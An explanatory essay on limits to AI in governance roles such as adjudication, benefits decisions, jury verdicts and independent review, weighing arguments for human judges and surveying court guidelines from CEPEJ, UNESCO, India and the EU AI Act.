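# Limits on AI in governance roles: voting, adjudication, determining rights and independent review

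## What it means for an AI to decide rather than assist

Courts, benefits offices, legislatures, company boards and review bodies make decisions that determine what other people may do, owe or receive. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people who work in these institutions have had easy access to generative models, which are AI systems, such as large language models, that produce text or other content in response to a prompt. These models can write a passable judgment or refusal letter in about a minute. Governments, judges and scholars disagree about whether a model may also decide the underlying question, or whether a human must decide it and use the model only for help.

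### Acts that bind

The dispute concerns a few kinds of act. A court finds a defendant guilty, or a company liable for a debt. An official rules that a person qualifies for a benefit, a licence or a visa. A judge or registrar determines someone's status or rights, such as who a child's legal parents are. Members of a jury, a board or a parliament vote. A reviewer with no stake in the matter re-examines someone else's decision and upholds it or sets it aside.

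Lawyers reserve the word "adjudication" for the binding resolution of a dispute or charge, in which someone hears the parties, finds the facts and applies the law to them. A wider group of decisions matters just as much to most people. JUSTICE (2025), a British law reform organisation, counts decisions on benefits, housing and immigration as part of the justice system. It calls this branch administrative justice and observes that it affects almost everyone.

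All these acts bind the person concerned, who must live with the result or take a formal step, such as an appeal, to escape it. Someone must also answer for them. A judge publishes reasons, a minister defends a decision in court, and a legislator faces the voters. In *AI and Public Law*, the UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) explained that English law puts no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, but statutes often do, and courts usually imply one where the decision is judicial in nature. In one leading case, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who sets a prisoner's tariff must show "how his mind is working".

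An AI decides when it settles a question with binding effect on someone's rights, duties or status. It assists when it does work that the decision-maker can use or reject, such as transcribing, searching for precedents or drafting.

A hypothetical benefit claim shows how hard it can be to separate assisting from deciding. Suppose a scheme pays an allowance to people who cannot walk 50 metres on most days. A woman with rheumatoid arthritis applies. At her interview she explains that on a good day she walks 200 metres, to the shop and back, and that she has about two good days a week. Under the scheme's rule she qualifies, but whether she receives the money depends on how those two facts are recorded and used before the decision letter is sent.

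### Rules, scores and generated text

Public bodies used computers in such decisions long before generative models existed. The simplest kind of system is a fixed-rule program, which applies conditions that people wrote in advance. For the allowance, it might award a claim if the claimant can walk 50 metres on fewer than half of all days, and otherwise refuse it. Such a program is what JUSTICE calls deterministic, because the same input always gives the same output. An auditor can point to the line of code behind a refusal. But the program is rigid, because it cannot deal with a circumstance that the people who wrote it did not foresee.

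To build a statistical risk score, analysts take thousands of old claims, note which contained errors, and fit a formula that turns the features of a new claim into a number, such as an 83% chance of error. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, calls such systems predictive AI and points out that they struggle with novel situations. Sales notes that in traditional statistics humans choose the variables and can say how much each one contributed to a score, whereas a learning algorithm finds its own patterns and provides no such breakdown. His example is the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which used an opaque algorithm to choose which claims for universal credit, the main British welfare payment, to investigate.

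When a model produces a score, someone still has to choose the threshold, decide what follows from the score and write to the claimant. A generative model writes the letter, including the findings, reasons and outcome, so the official only has to sign it.

### How a model comes to write "refused"

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its developers train it on a very large body of text to predict each token from the ones before, and then train it further to follow instructions. Given a claim file and an instruction to draft the decision, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the letter is complete. For a prompt x and a text y of n tokens, the probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

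P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The model generates the outcome the same way it generates the rest of the text, and the probability of each outcome depends on everything written before it. There is no separate test of whether the claimant qualifies. Developers can attach a search tool that adds real statutes and rulings to the prompt, which makes invented material less likely, but the model still drafts the decision in the same way.

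Suppose the draft has reached the words "The claimant therefore", and the model gives a 70% probability to continuations that refuse the allowance and 30% to continuations that award it. If the software samples from those probabilities, about three in ten drafts from the same file will award the allowance. Ferrari and colleagues note more generally that identical prompts may yield different results, which conflicts with courts' need for consistency. An operator can instead set the software to take the most probable token every time. Almost every draft will then refuse the allowance, in wording as firm as if the probability of refusal had been 99%.

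Draft guidelines for courts from UNESCO (2024), the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, describe chatbots as combining pieces of language "without any reference to meaning" and conclude that they cannot substitute for legal reasoning. The way chatbots produce text is not enough to support that conclusion. Only tests can show whether a system that predicts text answers legal questions correctly, whatever one thinks about its grasp of meaning. The mechanism does establish a narrower point about the reasons for the system's answers.

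The reasons in a generated ruling are also predicted text. If the outcome comes first, the model writes the reasons to fit it, so after "refused" it will supply grounds for refusal. Many newer models write out their working before they answer, and that working does affect the outcome. Even so, some feature of the file, such as the claimant's spelling or the order of the documents, may have influenced the outcome without appearing in the working. A fluent rationale therefore shows that someone could defend the result on those grounds, but not that those grounds produced it.

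Human officials rationalise too. Sales describes how English courts resist new reasons that a decision-maker offers after a challenge, because even someone acting in good faith may shape them to meet the criticism. He thinks the same concern should apply to automated systems, though he accepts that courts may have to be more open to later explanations where a system cannot give reasons at the time. He thinks judges should look hardest at cases where the responsible official cannot personally explain why the system reached its result. An official can at least be questioned about what she read and why it persuaded her, whereas a model asked the same questions generates more text, and it is just as uncertain how that text relates to whatever produced the first.

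### The claim, step by step

At intake, a chatbot could ask a woman with arthritis about her condition, check for missing documents and assign her claim to a fast or a full review. An official can still decide the claim either way if she files it. But if the chatbot's replies convince her that she has no chance and she gives up, no human ever sees the case.

Next, software transcribes the interview and correctly records the phrase "two good days a week". If it had written "two bad days" instead, an official who listened to the recording could have corrected the error, but one who read only the transcript would have had no reason to suspect it.

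The model then condenses forty pages of forms, medical letters and transcript into one. Every word of the summary is accurate, but it includes the line "walks to the shop and back (200 metres)" without saying how often, which is the fact that decides the claim. An official can restore that fact only with the full file and the time to open it.

For legal research, the model lists the relevant regulation and some earlier rulings. It might cite a ruling that does not exist. UNESCO reports that this has happened to judges and lawyers in the United States, South Africa and Brazil. Checking a database quickly exposes that error, but an omission is harder to catch. If the list lacks the one ruling on conditions that vary from day to day, the official has to know of it already or search for it without any sign that it is missing.

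So far the model has not answered any of the questions the law requires the official to answer. It does answer one when it recommends an outcome, such as refusing the claim because the claimant can walk 200 metres. The official is formally free to disagree, but the recommendation is right on the material in front of her.

The draft letter also makes it easier to refuse the allowance than to award it. The official can refuse by reading two pages and signing, but to award the allowance she must throw the letter away, return to the file and write new reasons, perhaps with a supervisor asking why she departed from the system.

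At the decision stage, the model assists if the official signs the letter, and decides if the office has set the system to send letters without a signature. The two letters may be identical, but only the signed one went through a person who had the power to stop it and can now answer for it.

On appeal, a model could summarise the case for the tribunal, compare the woman's grounds with the file and draft the ruling. The tribunal will probably learn about the two good days within minutes if it hears her in person. If it works from the earlier summary instead, it may repeat the mistake, which would then carry more authority because the case had been reviewed. A firm and well-written refusal may also discourage her from appealing at all.

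### Formal authority and actual influence

In that example, the official held full legal authority, but the summary determined the outcome. This legal problem is older than computers. Sales explains that when Parliament gives a decision to a particular person, that person may take advice but may not let the adviser dictate the result, and an English court has faulted a Home Secretary for acting as a "rubber stamp". He suggests that using an automated system could be lawful where the human decision-maker can show that their oversight was more than a token gesture, that they had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they considered all the relevant data. The official in the example had the authority, but she did not consider all the relevant data because she never read the interview.

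Whether an AI decides or assists depends as much on the judge's time as on legal power. Ferrari and colleagues report that a Brazilian judge closes over 2,000 cases a year on average, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day, in addition to procedural rulings. That leaves less than an hour for each final ruling in an eight-hour day. A judge with that workload has little time to check a plausible AI draft, even without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

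How often officials follow a tool's recommendations is an ambiguous measure of its influence. If they follow 998 of 1,000, the recommendations may be excellent or the officials may have stopped reading them. To tell which, an office could insert some recommendations it knows to be wrong and count how many the officials catch.

A system can also have formal authority without real influence over the outcome. If the scheme automatically awards the allowance to anyone whose doctor certifies a terminal illness, the program formally decides each claim because no human looks at it. But the people who wrote the rule settled every such case in advance, and they can answer for it. If a generative model took the program's place, nobody would have settled the cases beforehand. Sales regards it as an open question whether an automated system's output is legally a "decision" where a statute gives the power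 to a person, and whether a public body may use systems in which humans take no part in individual cases. Data protection law makes a related distinction between solely automated decisions, which a system makes without meaningful human involvement, and other decisions.

### Three positions and the present scale of use

One view is that only humans may perform these acts, on principle, however accurate the machine is. The International Association of Judges' *AI in judicial systems* records a position close to this from Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, who calls access to a human judge essential. A second view lets AI do any amount of supporting work but never decide. UNESCO's draft guidelines lean towards this view, advising courts not to rely exclusively on AI for decisions that may harm people's rights. A third view would let AI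 decide some classes of case, and Ferrari and colleagues mention regional projects in China that already offer "robojudges".

People who work in the justice system are already using AI tools, before the argument over their role is settled. UNESCO surveyed "judicial operators", including judges, court staff, prosecutors and lawyers, between September 2023 and April 2024. It found that 44% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, while 9% reported that their organisations had issued guidelines or provided AI-related training. According to UNDP, the UN's development agency, 73% of respondents to the same survey wanted mandatory regulation.

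These figures are often repeated, but they are rough. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) reports that the survey had 563 respondents from 96 countries, all from UNESCO's own network, and that half of the users had tried the tools only once or used them monthly. The paper's own surveys of Colombian court staff in 2024 found a similar pattern. About a third used AI for work before a 50-hour training course and nearly half did afterwards, mostly to search for information and write documents. Over 80% of users relied on free versions.

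A better sample now exists for the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues approached 502 randomly chosen federal judges in late 2025, and 112 replied (LawSites, *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*, 2026). More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4%, or about 25 judges, did so weekly or daily (Northwestern Engineering, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026). Because more than three-quarters of the judges approached did not reply, the true share could be well above or below that. The headline figures also include any kind of use, so a judge who runs one search counts as a user, as does one who adopts a generated draft unread.

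## Arguments that only humans should judge, whatever the accuracy of AI

A judge who uses AI to run a search still makes the ruling herself. Many lawyers and philosophers think judges should keep making rulings even if a model would rule more accurately. We can test whether one of their arguments is independent of accuracy by applying it to a hypothetical court that has thoroughly tested a model and found that it gets 2% of cases wrong, while the court's own judges get 5% wrong. If the argument loses its force there, it depends on accuracy.

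### Skills a better model might acquire

Some opponents of AI judges argue that a judge needs social skill to question witnesses and find the facts, legal skill to interpret rules and use discretion, and the ability to justify the result to the parties and to other lawyers. They say a language model has none of these, because it processes text without understanding the world the text describes. They think this is a difference in kind that more data or computing power will not remove.

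People who argue this way accept that human judges are poor at telling from a witness's manner whether she is lying, and that nobody can directly observe a judge's thinking either. They also accept that most constitutions do not reserve judicial office for humans as such, so the question is who can do the work. Their argument is therefore largely a prediction that machines cannot do it, and in the imagined court that prediction has mostly proved wrong.

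The argument about discretion is stronger. Sometimes the law requires a judge to choose among several permitted outcomes, such as prison sentences of different lengths within a range. A model trained on past rulings can predict what most judges would choose, but the law gives the choice to the judge in the case, who is free to differ from her colleagues. Because there is no single correct answer to score a model against, the dispute is about who is entitled to choose, and an accuracy score cannot settle that.

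### Answering for a decision

The most familiar argument about entitlement is that anyone with power over another person's rights should be answerable for how they use it. Answerable decision-makers can and must give their own reasons for a decision, and they stand to lose something if they abuse their power. A model has no salary, reputation or liberty to lose, so on this view nobody should give it that power.

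One argument for keeping human judges is that they can be held responsible for their orders. According to Oxford Political Review's *The Rule of Law in the Age of AI*, the US Senate Judiciary Committee recently rebuked two federal district judges who had issued and then withdrawn inaccurate court orders. Law clerks and interns had drafted the orders with generative AI, but the senators held the judges responsible. If a model had issued the orders on its own authority, the committee would have had no judge to hold responsible.

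Sceptics can reply that judges seldom face serious consequences. Between 1789 and 2024 the US Senate removed only eight federal judges from office, and judges are generally immune from claims for damages. Jurors do not explain their verdicts. An agency that ran a model could compensate a wronged litigant, publish the model's error rate and withdraw the model, so the litigant might get more from the agency than from a judge. An appeal court could also correct a model's ruling just as it corrects a judge's.

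This reply rebuts part of the argument. One purpose of sanctions is to make judges careful, and a model that is reliable without sanctions does not need them for that purpose. But the agency takes responsibility for the system as a whole, and a person who loses wants someone to answer for the decision in their own case. Suppose the model refuses the allowance to the woman with arthritis. The head of the benefits office can truthfully tell her that the model is right 98% of the time and that staff test it every month. She wants to hear why two good days a week counted against her, from someone who is prepared to say that the refusal was right. If an official had decided her claim, he would be that person, even if he had spent only ten minutes on her file. A more accurate model would leave fewer people in her position, but they would still have no one to explain and defend the decision.

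### Judges who could stand in the dock

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, expected defences of human judgment based on accuracy to weaken as machines improved. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they proposed a defence that doesn't depend on accuracy, which they call role-reversibility. They argue that citizens of a democracy are equals, so those who judge should also be open to judgment. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could later face the same charge before a jury that includes the neighbour's friends. A model cannot be put on trial for theft, so it cannot judge as an equal.

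This argument makes one claim about insight and another about equality, and a better model could answer only the first. The first claim is that people judge more fairly when they could be in the other person's place. In *AI is showing up in court cases*, the jury scholar Chakravarti says jurors cannot avoid imagining how it would feel to be the defendant. If being able to end up in the defendant's place matters because it gives jurors this insight, a machine that reproduced the insight would do as well.

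*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) offers some evidence that language models can reproduce part of how ordinary people judge what is reasonable. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would do or understand, and judges usually answer from intuition. Arbel repeated three published experiments on how ordinary people make such judgments, with language models in place of the human subjects, and collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each session began with no memory of the others, so a model could not adjust its answers for consistency. In one of the original experiments, people judged someone who skipped a precaution far more harshly when told that 90% of people take it than when told that 10% do, and the cost of the precaution hardly affected them. The models also gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost, even though legal textbooks emphasise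 costs and benefits.

The models were better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters, and they often exaggerated or flattened the effects. Arbel also tested group patterns in three areas of law, which falls far short of showing that a model can assess one defendant's situation accurately. He proposes that courts use models to check a judge's intuition about ordinary people and leave the final decision to the judge. Still, his results count against the idea that only a potential defendant can know how ordinary people think about blame.

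The claim about equality does not depend on insight, so no experiment of this kind can refute it. But human judges often fail to meet its standard. An immigration judge who is a citizen cannot be deported, and a healthy, well-paid official will probably never apply for the allowance she refuses to others. Defenders can answer that reversal need only be possible in principle, since the judge might have been born abroad and the official might fall ill. Illness is a real risk for the official, but the judge's foreign birth is only a thought experiment, which gives a much weaker reason to insist on a human. Role-reversibility is therefore most convincing where the people who judge live under the rule they apply, as jurors do under the criminal law.

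### Reasons that only imitate

In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) object to the reasons that a model would give. They imagine a benefits agency that scores each claim by how closely its wording resembles that of past successful claims. The score doesn't show why a claimant qualifies, so the agency has a chatbot write an explanation in the style of earlier decisions. They argue that the state must tell a refused claimant the grounds on which it acted, and that the chatbot's explanation doesn't meet this duty because it merely fits the result.

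Pasquale and Malgieri maintain that this objection would stand even if developers eliminated invented material and bias. They think "simulation of reasoning" is worse than "result-based reasoning", a term lawyers already use as an insult. They contrast their view with the law professor Eugene Volokh's. He would let courts use a program's written rationales if those rationales were indistinguishable from the ones expert human judges write.

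Pasquale and Malgieri also argue that writing out reasons can change a judge's mind. A judge with a hazy idea of a statute may find, when she tries to set out her reasons, that the statute does not support her. If software instantly produces a good argument for her first impression, she loses the chance to discover this. Satterthwaite (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, cites a related warning from UNESCO that judges who receive a machine's proposed result may start to write reasons for departing from it, when they should be explaining the decision itself.

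Juries are a difficult case for any argument that judges must give reasons, because they decide whether people go to prison and usually explain nothing. In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a jury need not give reasons, as long as the accused can understand the verdict from the rest of the trial, for example from precise questions the judge puts to the jurors. It ruled against Belgium because the questions at Taxquet's murder trial were too vague for him to understand why he was convicted. A binding decision can therefore be legitimate without reasons of its own, and an argument that requires every decision-maker to give reasons would wrongly rule out juries as well as AI.

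The objection to imitation passes this test, because a jury that gives no reasons does not mislead anyone about its grounds. But a model that returned only the word "refused" would not mislead anyone either. Any objection to that model has to rest on a separate duty to give reasons, which officials often have and jurors do not.

Better models could also resolve part of the objection, since anyone with access to a model can test whether its stated reasons match what drove the result. The benefits office could rerun the woman's claim with "two good days" changed to "six" to see whether the outcome changes, then with her spelling corrected to see whether it stays the same. Nobody can make a human official decide the same claim repeatedly with no memory of having seen it. If a model passed many such tests, the results might be better evidence of its grounds than a judge's opinion is of the judge's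 own.

In 2024, Pasquale and Malgieri described language models as incapable of applying law to facts. This is the part of their case most likely to have been weakened by progress since then. They would probably still object to the tested model, because they hold that a legal process needs "an authoritative human applying law to facts". That requirement is about who has authority, so a model could not meet it by giving better reasons.

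### The weight of a guilty verdict

A criminal court that convicts someone finds that they committed the crime and also condemns them. Chakravarti argues that, because of this condemnation, judging whether to punish includes feeling how grave it is to risk inflicting pain on an innocent person. On her account, a model may help with research and evidence, but it cannot do what jurors do because it calculates an outcome without feeling that gravity.

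She draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traced the rule that guilt must be proved "beyond a reasonable doubt" back to the Middle Ages. Christian jurors then were afraid to judge and punish, which they believed was God's role. By the 1700s courts had settled on the phrase to acknowledge that hesitation. Whitman suggested that requiring a unanimous verdict also gave jurors "moral comfort", because twelve people could share the responsibility.

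If the rule developed to help people who were afraid to condemn, a machine has no need of it in that form. It would need only a threshold. Suppose a legislature treats convicting an innocent person as ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and let p be the probability that the defendant is guilty. The expected cost of convicting is 10 × (1 − p), and the expected cost of acquitting is p. Convicting has the lower expected cost when

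10 × (1 − p) < p, which means p > 10/11, or about 0.91.

The court would then convict a defendant whose probability of guilt was 92%. If the model's probabilities were accurate, about eight in every hundred defendants with that score would be innocent.

Chakravarti replies that a model measures the quantity of uncertainty, while jurors must attend to its quality. An example from the philosophy of evidence illustrates the difference. A camera shows 23 of the 25 prisoners in a yard attacking a guard, but no faces are visible. The prosecutor picks one prisoner at random and charges him. The probability that he took part is 92%, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict him, because none of the evidence is about him in particular. The prosecutor could use the same evidence to get all 25 convicted, including the two who did nothing.

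That example shows that the simple threshold fails, but not that only a human can judge. Developers could train a model to recognise evidence of this kind, and a court could forbid the model to convict on that basis. Paying attention to the quality of doubt is a skill, so a better model might have it.

Whitman's history also gives limited support to today's human jury. Even if the reasonable-doubt rule once served jurors, defendants now rely on it to protect them from error, and an innocent defendant gains more from a court that makes fewer mistakes than from one that agonises over the verdict. England has allowed majority verdicts since 1967, so a jury there can convict even when a juror has doubts. Most convictions in England and the United States follow guilty pleas, with no jury verdict.

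The rest of the argument concerns blame. Chakravarti sees a verdict as a sign that a group of people is willing to bear accountability for imposing a punishment. On this view, the community convicts one of its members through people who speak for it. A model could correctly classify the defendant as deserving blame, but that would not amount to the community blaming him. Running the model twelve times would not help, since there would be nobody to share the responsibility. People who think the state punishes partly to express blame therefore have a reason to keep human verdicts however accurate machines become, but this reason does not apply for those who think punishment exists only to prevent crime.

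### A human judge as a right

Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur, argues from existing human rights. Her report, which the UN publicised in October 2025, treats a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal as an absolute right and concludes that it "requires access to a human judge". Her account of the legal framework states this conclusion without deriving it. The article *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human") similarly treats human adjudication as an implicit requirement of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and calls for an explicit one.

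Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair and public hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It applies when a court decides a criminal charge or a person's civil rights and obligations. The text does not include the word "human", and its drafters in 1950 had little reason to add it. To qualify, a machine would have to count as a tribunal, be independent and impartial, and be established by law.

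Independence means freedom from improper influence. A model can be influenced by its developer, who chooses how to train it, and by its operator, who writes its instructions, even though nobody can bribe it, threaten its family or offer it a promotion. Satterthwaite cites a warning from the UN Secretary-General that governments and private companies could influence courts through this training and these instructions. If a benefits ministry ran the model that heard appeals against the ministry, the tribunal would not be independent, however good its rulings were. A court that controlled its own model would have a much stronger claim to independence.

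Impartiality means being free of personal bias and appearing so to a reasonable observer. A model may carry bias from its training data. Testers can look for it by changing only a claimant's name or nationality across thousands of otherwise identical cases, which nobody can do with a human judge. A better model could pass those tests, but whether a reasonable observer would then regard it as impartial depends on public attitudes, which may change.

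A parliament could presumably establish an AI court by law, but it might not count as a "tribunal" under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must by its nature consist of judges chosen on merit, with both technical competence and moral integrity. It is hard to say what moral integrity would mean for software. However, the case was about irregularities in the appointment of human judges, and the court was not considering machines. The current wording of Article 6 supports human judges but does not settle the matter, so those who want a right to a human judge have good reason to ask for an explicit one.

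Even an explicit right to a human judge might forbid less than its supporters hope, because a person can have "access" to one through an appeal after a machine has made the first ruling. Some proposals for small claims work this way. The European Court already allows officials who are not independent tribunals to make a first decision, provided that a court with full powers can review it. A model could then refuse the woman with arthritis, and her right to a human judge would begin only when she appealed. The right would do little for her if she were too ill or discouraged to appeal.

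The right to a human judge belongs to the person it protects, who may prefer not to use it. People also have a right under human rights law to a hearing without unreasonable delay, and a trader owed €500 might prefer an AI ruling tomorrow to a judge's ruling next year. If the only objection to AI rulings is that they deny people a human judge, that objection does not apply to someone who freely chooses AI. It supports guaranteeing access to a human judge, but a ban on AI rulings needs a further reason.

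### Who appointed the decision-maker

One argument is that AI has no authority to rule. Authority to bind citizens comes from the citizens themselves, through a constitution and the appointments made under it, and nobody has appointed a model to judicial office. Oxford Political Review reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee gave this reason when it observed that the Senate confirms federal judges, "not computer software".

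This is right about the present law, but a legislature could change it. The Senate does not confirm the law clerks who draft opinions, or most of the administrative judges who hear disability claims. Lawmakers created those posts by ordinary legislation and could try to authorise a model in the same way, though in some courts they might need to amend the constitution. Good evidence that the model is accurate would be one reason to authorise it.

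Controlling an AI judge after its appointment is a harder problem. When a government appoints a human judge, the office belongs to that person, and nobody else may write her rulings. But a developer can replace a model with a new version under the same name, and the lawmakers who approved the old version will not have examined the new one. They could insist on a fixed version, but any faults in it would then remain until they approved a replacement.

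The public needs some way to remove a bad judge, but to protect judges' independence, a government must not be able to dismiss them for rulings it dislikes. Many countries therefore make removal slow and allow it only for serious cause. A government that wanted different outcomes from 2,000 judges would have to persuade or replace many of them, and people would notice. If one model made all the rulings, whoever controlled it could change every future outcome by editing its instructions, perhaps in secret.

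Satterthwaite is concerned about this kind of power because a few states and a handful of companies control the technology, and courts that rely on it may hand over the power to define what counts as knowledge. She wants the judiciary to control any innovation that might affect judges' decisions. In a UN statement republished by Scoop as *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use* (2025), she adds that humans, particularly judges, must decide how AI tools are designed and deployed. Courts could further reduce the danger by publishing a model's instructions and using several models from different developers. Greater accuracy would not reduce it, and might increase it if it led a court to dismiss the judges who could have noticed that the rulings had changed.

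### Which decisions each argument covers

The requirements of answerability and democratic control apply to every binding decision, from a parking fine to a murder conviction. They are lighter where lawmakers have already settled the case by a fixed rule, as with the automatic award for terminal illness, and become stricter as the decision-maker's discretion grows.

The argument from reasons applies to any decision for which the state owes someone an explanation, and it matters most when the decision goes against them. Pasquale and Malgieri would let an agency automate awards without written reasons in a small share of urgent and obvious cases, as a humanitarian exception outside the ordinary legal process. But they would never let it automate the refusal of a claim that was at all plausible.

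Only a finding of guilt carries the moral weight of condemnation. An official who withdraws an allowance can do a person more harm than a criminal fine would, but does not declare that the person has done wrong. Part of the argument might extend to detaining a psychiatric patient or removing a child from its parents, since a human should plausibly face the gravity of such an act even though nobody is to blame. The role-reversibility argument is also strongest in criminal trials. It has some force when officials decide on benefits they might one day need, but very little when citizens decide whether to deport foreigners.

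Article 6 covers civil disputes as well as criminal charges, but in *Maaouia v France* (2000) the European Court of Human Rights held that it does not cover decisions on the entry, stay and deportation of foreigners. A man facing deportation may lose his home, his work and his right to live with his family, yet he could not use Article 6 to demand a human judge. To object to a ruling by a model, he would have to rely on some other law, or on the argument that a person should answer for what the state does to him.

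## Supporting work that courts accept, and where drafting becomes deciding

Most courts that have written rules on AI let it help a judge prepare a ruling but require the judge to make the ruling herself. This keeps someone answerable for the outcome and lets courts save time on paperwork. The rule is easy to apply to a hearing timetable but much harder to apply to a finished draft judgment that needs only a signature.

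### Assistance without authority

The Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, has one of the most detailed versions of this rule. In December 2025, its commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted the *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts*. Under these guidelines, parties must always have access to a human judge and have a right to know which parts of a ruling were produced with the help of AI. They also state that AI output never binds the judge, and that judges should not delegate the decision, the legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence.

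CEPEJ also tries to protect judges from pressure to agree with the software. A judge may opt out of AI suggestions and need not explain why she departed from one. Not requiring an explanation addresses Satterthwaite's worry that judges will start writing reasons for disagreeing with a machine. But CEPEJ also wants procedural law to settle when the system runs, so that judges do not have to switch it on. A judge who did not want its suggestions would then have to opt out.

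UNESCO published the final version of its guidelines in the same month. They set out 15 principles, with advice for both courts and individual judges, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary* lists transparency, security, auditability and human oversight among the principles. UNESCO intends the guidelines as a reference point for national rules. With UNESCO's help, Paraguay's Supreme Court has since adopted rules that limit AI to a support tool, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*.

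In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) makes judges personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name and requires them to read the underlying documents. It does not expressly forbid judges from using AI to draft judgments. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, on the ground that public chatbots do not reason convincingly. That assessment dates from October 2025 and may stop being true as models improve, but judges would still have to read the documents.

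India has both a permissive national draft and a much stricter local policy. The draft, the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), would cover every court and tribunal in the country. ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026) reports that India's Chief Justice still called it a draft in a speech on 1 October 2026. Under the draft, no court could reach an outcome "solely" on the basis of AI output, but AI could produce advisory output on a verdict or sentence if a human judge then evaluated the question independently. This is looser than the flat ban on AI in adjudication that some newspapers described.

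The High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat went further in April 2026. Its policy bans using AI to draft orders and judgments, even if a judge reviews the output, Scroll.in reports. The court was worried about "gradual over-reliance on AI", according to the policy text reproduced by TaxGuru. The policy still allows AI for administration, research and translation (Prasad, 2026, *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*).

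### Disagreements behind the common rule

CEPEJ and the Indian Supreme Court start from opposite presumptions about adopting AI. CEPEJ tells courts to identify a problem first and to use generative AI only if conventional software would not solve it well. The Indian Supreme Court's draft presumes in favour of adoption, and a court that refused a tool would have to record its reasons. The draft also lets the responsible officer skip the usual check of an AI output if she records her reasons in writing. An officer with a long queue could write "insufficient time" on every file, unless a superior rejected that reason.

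How much parties learn about the use of AI in their own case would also depend on which rules apply. If a judge in England uses a chatbot to summarise both sides' arguments, she need not mention it, because judges there do not generally have to describe their preparatory work. Under CEPEJ's guidelines, the parties have a right to know. In India, the court would have to tell them only if the tool had materially assisted it, according to The Indian Express' *Inside SC's proposed regulations for AI use in courts*.

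The English approach treats a chatbot like a textbook, which judges can consult without disclosing it. But unlike a textbook, a chatbot's summary of a case can leave out a party's best argument, and a party who does not know about the summary cannot ask whether it did. India's threshold would spare parties notices about minor uses, such as correcting punctuation. However, it relies on the judge to decide what was material, and she may not have noticed that a summary omitted something important.

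Neither CEPEJ nor the Supreme Court of India has found a workable test for explainability. CEPEJ would allow only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. Read literally, that excludes almost every large language model, including those the same guidelines allow elsewhere. The Indian draft treats a system as explainable if it can give, on request, an account of its reasoning that a non-specialist can follow. Any good chatbot can produce such an account, whether or not it is true, so a court that accepted it without checking would approve almost any model.

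### Court tools under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, whereas CEPEJ and UNESCO can only advise. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and the high-risk uses in Annex III include helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. CEPEJ points out that the Act permits these tools, subject to strict requirements. Their developers must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep logs and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The article on oversight specifically requires that the people overseeing the system can stay alert to automation bias.

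Recital 61 of the Act adds that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains the purpose of a law and helps courts interpret it, but it creates no duty by itself. None of the Act's articles expressly bans an AI judge, so a member state that wants a firm ban needs to find one in its constitution or pass one. Italy passed a law in 2025 that reserves the interpretation of law, the assessment of evidence and the ruling to judges.

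The same recital excludes purely ancillary administrative work from the high-risk category, as long as it does not affect justice in individual cases. Its examples include anonymising judgments and communication between staff. A court can therefore use software to remove names from published judgments without taking on the high-risk duties.

Article 6(3) also exempts tools that fall under Annex III but pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence the outcome. The exemption covers tools that perform narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting incoming documents, or polish work a person has already finished. It also covers tools that look for unusual patterns in past decisions or do "preparatory" tasks before an assessment, such as indexing a file or translating documents. A tool that profiles people never qualifies. The developer decides whether its own tool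 is exempt and must document why.

It is unclear whether this exemption covers tools that write summaries. A tool that condenses a forty-page claim file into one page runs before the official's assessment, so a developer could call it preparatory. But in the case of the woman with arthritis, the summary left out the words "two good days a week", and that omission settled the claim. The developer could not have known in advance which omission would matter to which claimant. The condition about material influence is therefore a good reason to treat tools that summarise disputed evidence as high-risk, and to reserve the exemption for tools that do things like put the pages in date order.

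None of these high-risk duties applies to courts yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 through an amending law that took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, European courts depend on national law, data protection rules on solely automated decisions, and guidelines such as CEPEJ's.

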